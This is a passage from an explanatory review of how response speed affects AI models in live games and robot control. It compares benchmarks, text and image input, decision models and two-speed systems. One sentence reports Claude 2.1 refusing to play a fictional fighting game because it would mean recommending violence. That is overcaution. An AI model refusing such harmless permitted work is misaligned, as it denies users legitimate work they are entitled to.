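| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 13.3 | 2 | 22 |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 15.3 | 22 | 16 |

The first four models all lost more than half of their paused score under the Wall Clock, but for different reasons. Gemini 3.8 Flash lost only six points under the Token Clock and another 27 under the Wall Clock. Its answers were evidently short enough, and most of its loss came from delays that the Token Clock leaves out, such as waiting for the server and processing the image. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, lost 36 points under the Token Clock. Faster servers would help Gemini a good deal, but Kimi also needs to write less.

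The last two models are streaming models, built for quick live conversation. Their scores could not fall much, because they were low even when the task paused for each response. Each task is worth two points, so small differences in the table mean little.

The Token Clock is fairer than measuring real time in one way, since a company can't improve its score by renting faster machines. But it's less realistic. Models divide text into tokens differently, so 64 tokens isn't the same amount of reasoning for each of them. A model that actually runs at 200 tokens per second also doesn't score higher for its speed, though an engineer choosing a model for a robot would care about that speed.

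### People and agents

Tang and colleagues also recruited 27 people and collected five human attempts at each task. In the games, people succeeded 72.0% of the time and the best agent 31.7%. On the web tasks, people succeeded 7.3% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 52.2%. The web tasks put Astra ahead of people across all 50 tasks, at roughly 43% against 33%, so the overall average is a poor guide to who reacts better.

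The web tasks have long instructions and unfamiliar rules. People could read these for as long as they liked before starting, but they saw the page only once the clock was running. Tang and colleagues suggest that agents benefit from knowing how such sites work and from reading quickly, neither of which has much to do with reflexes.

The games are closer to what a robot has to do, but the gap between people and models in them probably exaggerates the models' weakness. People watched a continuously moving screen, while the agents received one picture per second, at reduced resolution, and could send at most one action per picture. If an enemy changes direction between two pictures, the agent can't detect the change until the next picture, however fast it runs. A better test would give the models more pictures per second, though they would then have more to process.

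### When more reasoning helps

Most frontier models let the user choose how much they reason before answering. In a paused game, extra reasoning takes up no game time. All six models that Tang and colleagues tested did better at high effort under the Paused Clock. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, went from 42% to 58%.

The live results are mixed. Under the Token Clock, high effort lowered Claude Opus 5's score from 44% to 30% but raised Kimi K3's from 24% to 36%. For the Wall Clock, Tang and colleagues cite Gemini 3.1 Flash Live as a case where more reasoning helped, because its score rose from 6% to 8%. That rise amounts to one task in one run, and over all three runs the model did slightly worse at high effort. Of the nine models they tested at both settings under the Wall Clock, six did worse on average at high effort, by about three to seven points, and the other three improved by about a point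 or less.

Consistent with this, Aggarwal and Welleck found that extra reasoning helped Astra when it had time to use it. Between its lowest and highest reasoning settings, its win rate rose from 8% to 9% in live games, from 42% to 57% in games slowed by a factor of 64, and from 58% to 75% in paused games.

Zhao and colleagues, however, found that high effort didn't lower scores even in live games. With one action per call, Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 30.0% to 36.7%, probably because their benchmark is more forgiving. A third of its games are turn-based, and a lost game starts again. The gain was larger when the model could write controllers, from 53.3% to 69.2%, which makes sense because a controller runs at the same speed however long the model took to write it.

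How much an agent should reason depends on the deadline, and a good agent would adjust this during play. In Tetris, there is time to think while a piece is high above the stack and almost none just before it lands. Current models adjust badly. Tang and colleagues had a copy of Astra sort 2,326 failed Wall Clock attempts by their main cause. It attributed 19% to reasoning for too long and another 13% to acting when the model should have waited, or waiting when it should have acted. In a driving game, Astra detected a gap in the road ahead and free pavement to the right, but chose to wait one second and crashed.

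### Only capable models are held back by speed

Pausing a game helps a model only if it can play the game. In Aggarwal and Welleck's tests, two small Qwen models won 0% and 1% of the live games, and only 1% and 2% of the games redesigned to need no quick action. A faster computer would therefore not have raised their scores much.

A year earlier, this was also true of the best models. *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) had models play ten games, mostly from the 1990s, including *Doom II* and *Kirby's Dream Land*. The two best models completed 0.48% of the benchmark. Because actions were out of date by the time they arrived, Zhang and colleagues added a version that pauses, with three of the games. The best score there was 1.6%, but it was higher only because it was averaged over three games instead of ten. Both leading models reached the same early checkpoint in *Kirby's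 Dream Land*, and nothing else, with or without the pause. GPT-4o did need the pause to get there, and Zhang and colleagues found that play improved in ways their checkpoints didn't measure. Still, these models mostly couldn't play the games even with unlimited time.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) got further in *Orak* by giving models the game state as text. They paused three of their 12 games for testing, including the strategy game *StarCraft II*. Three models won 75–100% of their paused *StarCraft II* matches against a hard computer opponent, but lost every match when the game ran without pauses. Against an easy opponent, GPT-4o kept winning without pauses although it took 27 seconds per step, while the smaller GPT-4o mini lost despite taking only 20 seconds.

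Pausing makes sense when the aim is to measure judgment. *GameWorld* pauses so that a slow model doesn't face a harder game than a fast one. But by late 2026 the best models had become good enough at the tasks that they scored much higher in paused games than in live ones, and speed is now a main bottleneck for them.

### Different clocks, different winners

Model rankings, including which model comes first, can also change depending on whether the tasks are paused or run in real time. In the Realtime-Bench table, Claude Opus 5 leads when the tasks are paused but ties for third in real time, while Kimi K3 drops from joint second to joint last.

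In *The World Won't Wait*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) found a sharper reversal. They compared GPT-6.1 Sol, which needed about 19 seconds per response, with Jev, a decision model (one that returns a structured choice and writes no free text), which needed about half a second. Both read text descriptions of six kinds of game, including Mario and Snake. With the games paused, GPT-6.1 Sol did better in five of the six. With the games running, its average progress score was 1.51 out of 100, compared with 13.51 for Jev. Both scores are low, but anyone choosing a model from the paused results would have chosen the worse one for running games.

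Delay changes the ranking of agents less when it is the same for all of them. *OmniGameArena* (2026) pauses the game during each model call, then advances it by the time the call took. In matches between two agents with the same delay, each completed about 18 actions per game, compared with a normal budget of about 42. Scores fell and draws became common, but the ranking mostly stayed the same.

If models rank differently in paused and live games, the two rankings can't both predict which model will be best on a fast robot. The live ranking is the more plausible predictor, but it was measured with particular models, servers and reasoning settings, and the order may change if any of these does.

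### The delays these clocks leave out

The game experiments vary only one of the three parts of a robot's latency, the computing time. Aggarwal and Welleck built a connection that usually keeps the time from sending an action to receiving the next screenshot below 50 ms, and Tang and colleagues stop the clock while their software carries out a click. Both are good ways to isolate the model's own delay. But a model that is just fast enough for a game could still be too slow for the joystick robot of Javed and colleagues, where the delay was more than three times as long even without the network's computing time.

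The clicks and key presses in these games are also exact, so the results provide no evidence about touch, force or motors, whichever clock the researchers use. Aggarwal and Welleck leave open whether progress on their minigames would carry over to complete games or physical devices.

The pace also differs from that of robot control. People in the Realtime-Bench study acted a little more than once per second, so a model that matched them would be quick enough to decide which way to dodge but far too slow to run a robot's control loop.

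Still, if a model fails a live game because it is too slow, that is good evidence that it is also too slow for a robot task with a similar deadline, at least if it has to choose each movement itself. Passing the game is much weaker evidence that it could do the robot task, since the arm might still miss or drop an object.

Many robot tasks have no such deadline. A mug on a table stays put however long the model takes to respond, so the score from the paused game may be more relevant to picking it up.

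## Text or images as input: speed, information and errors

How much the choice between text and images affects a program's reaction time depends on what else takes up time and on where the text description comes from. A sentence is much smaller than a picture, which can make text the faster input. But programs that read text can also differ widely in speed. In the comparison by Pan and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol and the decision model Jev both read text, and Jev responded about 40 times as fast.

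A model can receive a scene as text or as images. With text, another program writes a description, such as "obstacle 4 metres ahead, approaching at 8 metres per second, runner on the ground", and the model reads it. With images, the model has to find the obstacle and work out its speed from several frames. The description saves the model some work, but the frames contain details that nobody thought to describe. If the description leaves out a second obstacle behind the first, the model can't recover that information by reasoning.

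Some systems supply both text and images. In Realtime-Bench, Tang and colleagues sent most models a screenshot and a text list of the elements they could click, so that a model wouldn't fail just by misjudging a button's coordinates.

### Where the time goes

For a model that writes its answer, the latency is roughly

$$L = t_{\text{perceive}} + \frac{n_{\text{in}}}{r_{\text{in}}} + \frac{n_{\text{out}}}{r_{\text{out}}} + t_{\text{act}}.$$

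Here $t_{\text{perceive}}$ is the time to capture the scene and turn it into input, $n_{\text{in}}$ and $n_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of tokens the model reads and writes, $r_{\text{in}}$ and $r_{\text{out}}$ are its reading and writing speeds in tokens per second, and $t_{\text{act}}$ is the time to carry out the action. Reading is much faster than writing because a model can process its input tokens together but has to produce its output one token at a time.

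The following figures are illustrative, not measured. Suppose a text description takes 150 tokens and an image frame takes 1,000. The model reads 10,000 tokens per second, writes 100 tokens per second, and answers with only a five-token command. Acting takes 20 milliseconds (ms) in every case. A real robot would need longer to act, but that wouldn't change the comparison between inputs.

| Illustrative time in ms | Text from a game engine | Text from a robot's sensors | Image |
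|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | 1 | 40 | 5 |
| Reading | 15 | 15 | 100 |
| Writing 5 tokens | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Acting | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 86 | 125 | 175 |

With such a short answer, text from the game engine halves the latency. If the model writes 100 tokens instead, enough for a few sentences of reasoning and a command, writing takes a second and the totals become 1,036, 1,075 and 1,125 ms. Text still saves 89 ms, but that is only 8% of the total and less time than the model needs to write nine tokens.

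The assumed writing speed is realistic. Gemini 3.8 Flash took about 8 ms per token to write the long Gomoku answer that made it lose its first move. Replacing the screenshot with a sentence would have saved almost no time. So the number of words written usually affects response time most, and the choice between text and image input matters mostly for models that write very little.

The exception is a model that keeps many old frames. At the speeds above, rereading 20 frames would take two seconds. Tang and colleagues avoid most of this delay by letting models reuse computation from input they have already read. This works only while the earlier input stays unchanged, so their software removes old screenshots in blocks of ten instead of one at every step. They also shrink each screenshot to 768 by 432 pixels.

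### Who writes the description

A game engine stores the exact position of every object, so it can produce a text description with almost no computation. A robot's software must first find the mug in the camera image, estimate its distance, and track it from frame to frame to get its speed. Each step takes time (40 ms in the table) and can introduce errors.

A model that reads only a description of a scene can't check it for errors. "Mug 40 centimetres to the left" reads the same whether the detector's confidence was high or low. The description could include that confidence, or the model could also receive the image, but either would take up some of the time that the text was meant to save. A model that reads images also makes errors, but it has access to the evidence.

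*LLM Colosseum*, a project that made language models fight each other in the arcade game *Street Fighter III*, falls between the two cases. According to one of its four makers, the original program from March 2024 located the fighters by looking for fixed pixel colours. A 2025 remake used a neural network to detect them instead. Even in a game, someone may have to build a small perception system to get a description of the scene, although fighters with known colours are much easier to find than a mug in a dim kitchen.

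Researchers were comparing explicit scene descriptions with raw pixels before language models played games. In *Does Computer Vision Matter for Action?* (2019), Zhou, Krähenbühl and Koltun trained networks to drive in *Grand Theft Auto V* and to fight in a version of the shooter *Doom*. Some networks received only the frame, while others also received maps derived from it, showing for example how far away each pixel was or what kind of object it belonged to. The networks with maps learned faster, performed better and coped better with unfamiliar surroundings. The maps helped even when a vision network had to estimate them from the frame. This is good evidence for working out the structure of a scene before choosing an action, but not for using text to describe it, because the maps were images that kept a value for every pixel.

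### Street Fighter: faster or smarter

A *Street Fighter* tournament between text-reading and image-reading players would not reliably show which kind of input works better, because other differences between the players also affect who wins. The history of *LLM Colosseum* has several examples. When an Amazon employee ran the project on other companies' models, Claude 2.1 refused to fight because that meant recommending violence, even though the violence was fictional. A refusal counts as a loss, regardless of how fast the model reacts or how well it reads the screen. Server speed also matters, so much that the chip company Groq used the game to advertise its hardware. In the 2025 remake, a version of the small model Qwen3-8B beat GPT-5, but its maker had trained it for the game and run it on servers set up for the purpose, and either change could have produced the win.

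In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed most of these confounds. They also used *Street Fighter*, but all their players came from one family of models, Qwen2.5, and ran on the researchers' own graphics processors. Every player read text that gave a short game state, its recent actions and a list of its character's moves. They varied the speed by changing the size of the model and the number of bits used for each number inside it. Fewer bits make a model faster but less accurate. Their method, FPX, uses 4 bits in the layers that tolerate it best and 8 in the rest.

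| Parameters (billions) | Average bits | Response time (ms) | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.8 | 195 | 5.99 |
| 7 | 7.2 | 354 | 2.33 |
| 3 | 8 | 222 | 2.19 |
| 3 | 16 | 349 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 8 | 394 | −0.44 |
| 1.5 | 8 | 142 | −1.25 |

The ratings come from matches between the models. The 3-billion-parameter model at 16 bits and the 7-billion-parameter model at 7.2 bits both take about 350 ms, but the larger one has the better rating, so the quality of a model's decisions still matters. The 3-billion model does better at 8 bits than at 16, winning 72.5% of direct matches between the two versions. The 8-bit version is essentially the same player with faster responses, so speed matters too.

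Using 4 bits in 30% of the layers raised the win rate to 80%, only three more wins in 40 matches. With 4 bits in 60% of the layers, the player responded in 178 ms but won just 12.5% of its matches.

Kang and colleagues put the game's limit at around five actions per second, because each move takes about 200 ms to complete. Being faster than that gave the smallest model, at 142 ms, no advantage to make up for its poor decisions. Robots have similar limits. An arm that accepts commands at 15 Hz can't use a new decision more often than every 67 ms.

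The right balance between speed and judgment also depends on the task. In a simulated stock-trading test, Kang and colleagues found that a 14-billion-parameter model with a response time of 713 ms gained 26.5% in a day, while the best 7-billion-parameter model with FPX responded in 386 ms and lost 7.3%. Catching an object is probably more like the fighting game than like trading, but the length of the deadline alone can't establish that. Because all the models in the fights read text, that experiment measures the value of speed and judgment but doesn't compare text with images.

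### Models that choose instead of writing

If writing takes most of the time, one remedy is to use a decision model, which receives a question and its possible answers and returns one of them, usually with a probability. Diogo Almeida, the founder of TypeSafe, describes one such model, Jev, in the launch post *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (2026). Jev produces all its outputs at once instead of one token after another, and Almeida gives a response time of 70–500 ms.

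AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), a conference page about the company, lists the kinds of question that Jev accepts. A Choice picks from named options, a Score rates the input, and a Noul estimates how likely a statement is to be true. For the runner, a Choice might be between jumping, sliding and running on. A developer can send several questions in one request, and Jev answers each independently, which saves time but may produce answers that conflict. For a robot arm, someone would also have to divide continuous movement into options such as "two centimetres left", and the arm could make only the movements listed.

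TypeSafe trains Jev so that answers given a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. A robot could use these probabilities to stop when the model is unsure. Jev can still choose the wrong answer. Almeida writes that it "*can't* hallucinate", which is true only in the sense that it can't return anything outside the permitted answers.

OpenAI's competing product, the Decisions API, is built on its small model GPT-6 Luna and accepts images as well as text. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) reports that it is up to ten times as fast as Luna through the company's ordinary interface. 杨's *OpenAI 推出 Decisions API，与 Jev 正面竞争* (2026), a news item on the Chinese site DoNews, gives a response time of about 150 ms.

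Tang and colleagues measured both on Realtime-Bench. Jev took 0.469 seconds per decision on average, within TypeSafe's range. OpenAI's model took 1.126 seconds, more than seven times the reported figure. They reached OpenAI's model through an intermediary service, sent it screenshots, and sometimes had to combine several choices into one action, such as typing a word. Any of these could have added time. Whatever the cause, a response time from a launch announcement is a poor basis for designing a control loop.

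Jev was the fastest of the 12 models but completed only 8% of the tasks in all three attempts. GPT-6 Astra at high effort took almost four seconds per decision and completed 36%.

Jev's 8% is a share of all 50 tasks, including 20 games that it never played and that count as failures. The version that Tang and colleagues used, 1.13, can't take screenshots. For the web tasks, their software replaced the picture with text from the browser's accessibility tree, the outline of a page that screen readers use, plus some notes on how things look. For the games, they judged that this kind of text left out too much. Jev succeeded in all three attempts at each of four tasks, which is 8% of the 50 tasks but 13% of the 30 web tasks it attempted.

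Jev completed 20% of the web tasks, averaged over its three runs. That is well below Astra's success rate but above that of the human participants. Requiring three successes also lowers the score, since a model that passes a task twice and fails once gets no credit for that task. OpenAI's model scored 4%, though software or service faults spoiled 26 of its 150 runs.

Still, a half-second response doesn't help if it is wrong, and the fast models often misjudged when to act. Tang and colleagues found that only 0.7% of the failures of Jev, OpenAI's model and the streaming model Gemini 3.8 Live came from thinking for too long, while 26.1% came from misjudging whether to act or wait. Such misjudgments caused 12.7% of the other models' failures at low effort and 9.5% at high effort.

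Jev played the games of Pan and colleagues, which were described in text. It is absent from the Realtime-Bench games because they had no such description, so its absence does not show that it is unable to play them. A newer version, Jev 1.14, can draw a box around a target in an image. AI Engineer reports that TypeSafe considers this feature suitable for prototypes.

### A player that decides in two milliseconds

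Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) wanted to find out what remains of the problem when the model itself is almost instantaneous. In *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, they trained a tiny model to play ViZDoom, a research version of *Doom*. The model has about 266,000 parameters and runs on an ordinary processor. In the main test, the player has 26 bullets and can turn, sidestep and shoot at approaching enemies. The score is hit accuracy, the share of shots that hit.

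The tiny player receives a text description of the game instead of an image. A script takes the enemies' positions from the game engine and writes a short sentence giving the direction and distance of up to three enemies, whether the gun is ready and roughly how much ammunition remains. The player reads this sentence and picks one of seven actions. It learned by behaviour cloning from 300 games played by a "teacher", a hand-written program that reads the exact coordinates, aims at the nearest enemy and fires only when the enemy is inside a narrow cone.

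The median decision takes 2.14 ms. The game runs at 35 ticks per second, so a tick lasts 28.6 ms. A common way to estimate the cost of a delay is to count held ticks, the ticks during which the previous action continues because the new one isn't ready:

$$m(L) = \left\lceil \frac{L}{\Delta} \right\rceil - 1.$$

Here $L$ is the decision time, $\Delta$ is the length of a tick, and the brackets mean rounding up. A decision that takes 100 ms lasts 3.5 ticks, which rounds up to 4, so the game holds the old action for 3 ticks. A decision that takes 2.14 ms lasts 0.07 ticks, which rounds up to 1, so the game holds the old action for 0 ticks. The result is also 0 ticks for a decision that takes 16 ms, and 90% of the player's decisions are faster than that.

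Counting held ticks therefore predicts almost no loss. When Shin and colleagues converted delays into held ticks, the player hit 98.6% of its shots, but it hit only 83.8% when they ran the same 18 games live, a loss of 14.8 percentage points.

### Waiting like the model, deciding like the teacher

The live loss could come from late decisions or from worse ones. To separate these, Shin and colleagues made the teacher wait as long as the tiny player. Before each action, the waiting teacher sends a request to the server on which the player runs, waits for the answer, throws it away and then carries out its own decision. It has the player's delays and the teacher's judgment. With $a$ for hit accuracy,

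$$a_{\text{teacher}} - a_{\text{player}} = \underbrace{a_{\text{teacher}} - a_{\text{waiting}}}_{\text{time loss}} + \underbrace{a_{\text{waiting}} - a_{\text{player}}}_{\text{quality loss}}.$$

In a first study on a Windows computer, the teacher hit 95.5% of its shots, the waiting teacher 86.8% and the player 80.0%. The time loss, which is the gap between the teacher and the waiting teacher, was 8.7 points. The quality loss, which is the gap between the waiting teacher and the player, was 6.8 points. In a larger study with 56 different games, the time loss was 6.5 points and the quality loss was 6.3 points.

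A time loss this large is odd for a model that needs two milliseconds. Shin and colleagues then repeated the larger study on a Linux computer, where the time loss disappeared (−0.1 points) and the quality loss stayed at 5.6. Between 7% and 9% of ticks had passed without a new decision on the Windows machine, compared with fewer than 0.1% on the Linux machine. Most of the lost time evidently came from how the Windows machine scheduled programs and passed messages between them, not from the network's calculations.

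The waiting teacher is a clever control, but on the Windows machine its delays only roughly matched the player's. In two of the five pairs of runs in the first study, the shares of missed ticks differed by more than the researchers had planned to accept. They therefore ran a further experiment on the Linux machine, imposing the same schedule of delays on every player. The quality loss there was 5.8 points, so it doesn't depend on the imperfect matching. The time loss was 9.8 points, which in this experiment came from the delays the researchers had imposed.

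The effect of a missed tick also depends on the scene, so there is no general way to convert milliseconds of delay into points. In the shooting test, holding each action for two extra ticks lowered hit accuracy by 58.9 points, probably because a turn that goes on too long swings past the target. In another scene, where the player runs down a corridor, holding each action for four ticks raised the average score considerably.

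### Where the worse decisions come from

The quality loss includes any harm from replacing exact coordinates with a sentence. To check for this, Shin and colleagues had the teacher decide from the sentence as well, and found no measurable drop in accuracy, even though the sentence rounded an enemy's direction to three degrees and its distance to 100 units. This result is encouraging for text input, but the sentence came from the engine and was always correct. A robot's description would also contain mistakes, which the experiment doesn't test.

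Most of the quality loss seems to come from a weakness of behaviour cloning. The player learned from situations that the teacher got into, but its own small mistakes led it into different ones. In the teacher's situations, it chose the same action as the teacher 98.4% of the time. In its own games, agreement fell to 88.8%, and nearly half of the sentences it read with an enemy in view and ammunition left had never appeared in its training data. Its typical error was to turn the wrong way.

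A method called DAgger targets this weakness. The player plays, the teacher records what it would have done at each moment, and the player trains again with these corrections added. After two rounds, hit accuracy in the 56 games rose by 2.6 points on the Windows machine and 3.1 on the Linux machine. Adding the same amount of data from the teacher's own games didn't help, so the gain came from the kind of data, not the amount. But the gain is modest. The same player scored 80.0% in one session and 83.8% in another on the same games, a larger difference than retraining made.

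The method also needs a good teacher. In the corridor scene, the hand-written teacher only runs and dodges. On the Linux machine, the player that copied it scored slightly better than the teacher, and the teacher's corrections didn't improve the player further. For a robot, a comparable teacher might be a program that gets exact positions from a motion-capture system, but many tasks have no program good enough to copy.

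Splitting the loss helps an engineer because the two parts need different repairs. On the Linux machine, retraining helped, but a faster model would have gained nothing. Where imposed delays caused a 9.8-point time loss, retraining could at best have removed the other part. A text-reading robot that reacts badly could be slow, badly trained or getting wrong information from its sensors. Shin and colleagues' control could be extended to this last case by having the same waiting teacher decide once from exact positions and once from the sensors' description. The difference would be the loss caused by perception errors.

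### A deadline on a conveyor belt

In a game, a late action is usually just a worse action, but some machines need a decision by a fixed deadline. Shin and colleagues therefore built a simulated inspection line, where a part passes a camera and 400 ms later reaches a gate that can divert it. If no decision has arrived by then, the part goes through, even if it is defective. As in the game, the player gets no image from the camera, only a sentence that the simulator writes from its own data.

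Delays of up to 380 ms did not affect the exact teacher's results. From 400 ms onwards, every decision came too late, so the teacher and the trained player both let every part through and their results were identical. With no added delay, the player had let 11.2% of the defective parts through, so its judgment was clearly worse than the teacher's, but better training would not have helped at delays of 400 ms or more.

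The cutoff is less sharp when delays vary, and an average response time doesn't show how often responses are late. With an average delay of 360 ms that varied by up to 50 ms either way, the teacher was late for 30.4% of the parts. The trained player had a similar problem when Shin and colleagues ran four simulations at once on one computer. Its typical response still took under 4 ms, but one in a hundred took 67 ms or more, and with added delays of 340–370 ms it was late for between 6% and 13% of the parts. With one simulation at a time, it was late for well under 1%.

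A real robot has to fit all its delays into the same 400 ms budget. The joystick robot of Javed and colleagues had about 165 ms of latency before its network did any computing, which would leave 235 ms. With the illustrative figures from the table, describing the scene and reading the description would take another 55 ms. The remaining 180 ms would be enough to write 18 tokens, with no margin for a slow response.

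## Combining a fast model with a slow one

A model that reasons for several seconds can't meet a 400 ms deadline, but it can still be useful if something faster acts in the meantime. Game and robotics researchers have tried having the slow model advise a faster one, write a control program before the action starts, plan for a situation it expects, and send several actions at once. All four methods make the system act partly on old information, which causes problems when the scene changes unexpectedly.

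### A slow model that advises a fast one

*The Latent Bridge* (Li and Shi, 2026) pairs two existing models to play Atari games. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking reasons well but takes about 1.5 seconds per response. MiniCPM-o 4.5 reacts much faster but plans poorly. The fast model picks an action 15 times per second without waiting for the slow one. The slow model supplies new advice roughly once per second, so the fast model uses each piece of advice for about 15 actions.

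Li and Shi compared two channels for this advice. With the text channel, the slow model writes a few sentences, typically about 300 characters, and the software adds them to the fast model's prompt. In *Road Runner*, the sentences describe where the pursuing coyote, the nearest birdseed and the obstacles are. The slow model gets these positions from the game's memory, a source a robot wouldn't have.

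With the learned channel, a small network called the bridge takes numbers from the slow model's inner layers and converts them into eight vectors, which the fast model receives like eight extra words. Li and Shi left both large models unchanged and trained the bridge to minimise

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_L \,\|\, \pi_T),$$

a measure of how much the fast model's action probabilities with the learned channel, $\pi_L$, differ from those with the text, $\pi_T$. The bridge thus learns to imitate the effect of the text, so it has little chance of helping in a game where the text is useless.

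The table gives average scores over 12 episodes. Li and Shi used separate episodes to tune how each version turns its probabilities into actions.

| Game | Fast model alone | With text | With learned channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 273 | 401 | 628 |
| Road Runner | 0 | 475 | 608 |
| River Raid | 994 | 639 | 566 |
| Seaquest | 57 | 143 | 125 |
| Q\*bert | 65 | 185 | 146 |
| Enduro | 4 | 3 | 2 |
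| Space Invaders | 135 | 162 | 142 |

The learned channel clearly outperformed text in *Ms. Pac-Man* and *Road Runner*. In the other five games, the differences were too small to distinguish from noise. In *River Raid*, the fast model did best without any advice.

The *Road Runner* result is weaker evidence about reasoning than it seems. The fast model scored zero alone because its top-ranked action was to do nothing, even with the coyote closing in. Its output layer, the small part that turns its internal state into a joystick action, had been trained on prompts without advice. When Li and Shi retrained that layer with sample advice in half of the prompts, the fast model scored 958 alone, 1,000 with text and 925 with the learned channel. Most of the original gain evidently came from compensating for a badly trained fast model. The same retraining ruined performance in *Ms. Pac-Man*, where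 scores with both channels fell to about 60 points.

Li and Shi also tested what the eight vectors contribute. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, random vectors raised the score from 256 to 387 and trained ones raised it to 628, so about 35% of the gain came from having extra positions to compute with. The trained vectors changed by only 3–8% from one piece of advice to the next. They mostly encode which game is on the screen, so the bridge seems to work more like a fixed instruction for each game than like tactical advice that changes during play.

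The scores also don't show that the pair could keep up with a live game. At 15 Hz, the fast model has 67 ms per action. For the scores in the table, it processed every image afresh, which took about 157 ms per action on Li and Shi's computer. It needs only 33 ms per action, or 38 ms with the bridge, if it processes one image and reuses the result for four actions.

Old advice can be worse than none. When Li and Shi added the previous piece of advice to the current one in the prompt, the *Road Runner* score fell from 608 to 8, and with three pieces it fell to zero. The advice had no time stamps, and an obstacle's position from two seconds ago is useless to a character running at full speed. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, where the layout of pellets changes slowly, using three pieces of advice lowered the score by only 14%.

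### Robots with two speeds

Robot designers use the same split, but their slow parts are much faster. NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025), a model for humanoid robots, uses a vision-language model to process the camera images and the instruction at 10 Hz. A second network turns the result into motor commands at 120 Hz. In Figure's *Helix*, the slow part has 7 billion parameters and runs at 7–9 Hz, while the fast part has 80 million and runs at 200 Hz.

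These slow parts are more than ten times as fast as Li and Shi's reasoner because they don't generate text. GR00T N1 takes the numbers it needs from a middle layer of its vision-language model. Neither robot's "system two" works through a problem step by step.

GR00T N1's fast part produces actions in chunks of 16, and each chunk takes 63.9 ms. New camera images can therefore change its commands at most about 16 times per second, well below the 120 Hz figure.

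In Helix, the slow part writes a single vector into shared memory, and the fast part reads the latest version along with newer camera images. If the robot is reaching for a blue mug and the mug slides, the fast part can follow it without waiting for a new vector. But if someone says "take the red one instead", the fast part will keep reaching for the blue mug until the vector changes, which takes at least a tenth of a second.

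To prepare the network for this delay, Figure trains the two parts on observations from slightly different times, offset to match the delay on the real robot, so the fast part learns to work with slightly old guidance. Figure and NVIDIA both train the two parts together, which lets the slow part learn to send what the fast part can use. In Li and Shi's pair, by contrast, adding text advice changed the original output layer's preferred action 70–90% of the time, whether or not the new action was better.

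Figure's announcements don't compare the split design with a single-speed one, so it is hard to tell from them how much the split helps. Figure showed a robot running Helix 02, the version with the extra 1,000 Hz layer for balance, unloading and reloading a dishwasher in 61 consecutive actions. The Decoder's *figure ai shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* points out that the company gave no error rates or number of attempts.

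Better figures exist for the next version, Helix 2.5, but they measure the effect of its training data. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *人形机器人可“自主做家务”，Figure发布Helix 2.5模型* (2026), Figure tested the model in 30 homes new to the robot. Pretraining on recordings of human behaviour raised the success rate from 8% to 56% with the same architecture and task data.

### Reflexes written in advance

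A slow model can also write the fast controller, as GPT-6 Astra did when Aggarwal and Welleck let it write scripts for their minigames. *Cultivating Game Sense for Yourself* (Lu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes GameSense, an earlier system that takes this approach in commercial games. The vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL handles menus and navigation directly. When a fight starts, it hands control to a module it wrote beforehand.

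For shooting and ordinary fights, the module is a set of rules. In the shooter *DOOM*, an object detector finds the enemies, and the program shoots at them until the detector finds nothing several times in a row. Boss fights in *Black Myth: Wukong* are harder to reduce to rules, so there the module is a small network trained by reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-VL chooses which actions the network can use, writes the reward and adjusts it based on the training statistics.

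Lu and colleagues compared GameSense with Cradle, an agent that pauses the game while its model chooses each action. Over 20 attempts per task, GameSense won 95% of its fights with ordinary enemies in *Black Myth: Wukong* and 60% of its boss fights. Cradle won 25% of its ordinary fights and no boss fights, and without pausing it won no fights of either kind. The two did about equally well at menus and navigation.

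Slow responses can't fully explain Cradle's losses. *DOOM* can be paused at any moment, giving Cradle unlimited time to choose each command, yet it succeeded against slow-moving enemies only 10% of the time, compared with 85% for GameSense. Even with that extra time, single commands are probably at a disadvantage against a module that keeps adjusting its aim. GameSense had also improved its modules over three rounds before the test. This made a great deal of difference in the boss fights, where the first version of the module won only 10% of the time.

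A module responds quickly to changes its author expected but may not respond to others. The shooting module, for example, has a list of things for the detector to look for, and the detector may miss an enemy that isn't on it. The slow model can extend the list afterwards, but by then the character may be dead. Lu and colleagues also found that modules sometimes got worse as fixes for individual failures accumulated, and they recommend stopping after three rounds of revision.

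The researchers also had to decide in advance which modules each game needed. When they left this to the model, it designed a nearly identical module for every monster it met and took so long that they had to pause the game.

Robot engineers have long written fast controllers in advance, but by hand. In Helix 02, Figure replaced 109,504 lines of this code with System 0, a trained network. The closest match in GameSense is the boss-fight module, which is also trained by reinforcement learning before it is needed. But the module could be trained in the real game, using a cheat that moved the character back into position after each death, while System 0 was trained in simulation.

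### Acting on a predicted scene

If a scene is predictable, a system can work out its next actions before the next observation arrives. In *Accelerating Multi-modal LLM Gaming Performance via Input Prediction and Mishit Correction*, Lin, Sun and colleagues (2025) adapted this idea from speculative decoding, in which a fast method drafts several words of text and a large language model then checks them together. They tested it only on a simulated humanoid learning to walk across a plane in standard physics software, not on a game.

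Their starting point is TD-MPC2, an existing controller that has learned to predict how the body will move. It normally makes a new plan at every step and carries out only the first action. Lin and colleagues store the next planned actions as well, together with the state the controller expects at each step. When a new observation arrives, the system computes the mismatch

$$d_t = \lVert z_t - \hat{z}_t \rVert,$$

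where $z_t$ is the controller's internal description of the actual state and $\hat{z}_t$ is the one it predicted. If the mismatch is small or moderate, a small network corrects the stored action. If it is above a threshold, the system throws the stored actions away and makes a new plan.

Over 500 steps, this reduced the number of plans from 500 to 282 and the average time per step by 25%. The total reward fell from 935 to 869. Carrying out three planned actions without the corrections reduced the reward by 84.8%. Even in this regular task, only 20 of the 282 plans lasted all three steps, and 84 lasted just one.

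The mismatch check offers some protection when the scene changes. If someone pushed the humanoid, the prediction would be far off and the system would plan again. But that step would take the full planning time, so the method is slow when something unexpected happens. A robot with a strict deadline has to allow for that delay, even if the average step is faster. The simulator waits for each action, so the reported rewards don't reflect the effect of late actions.

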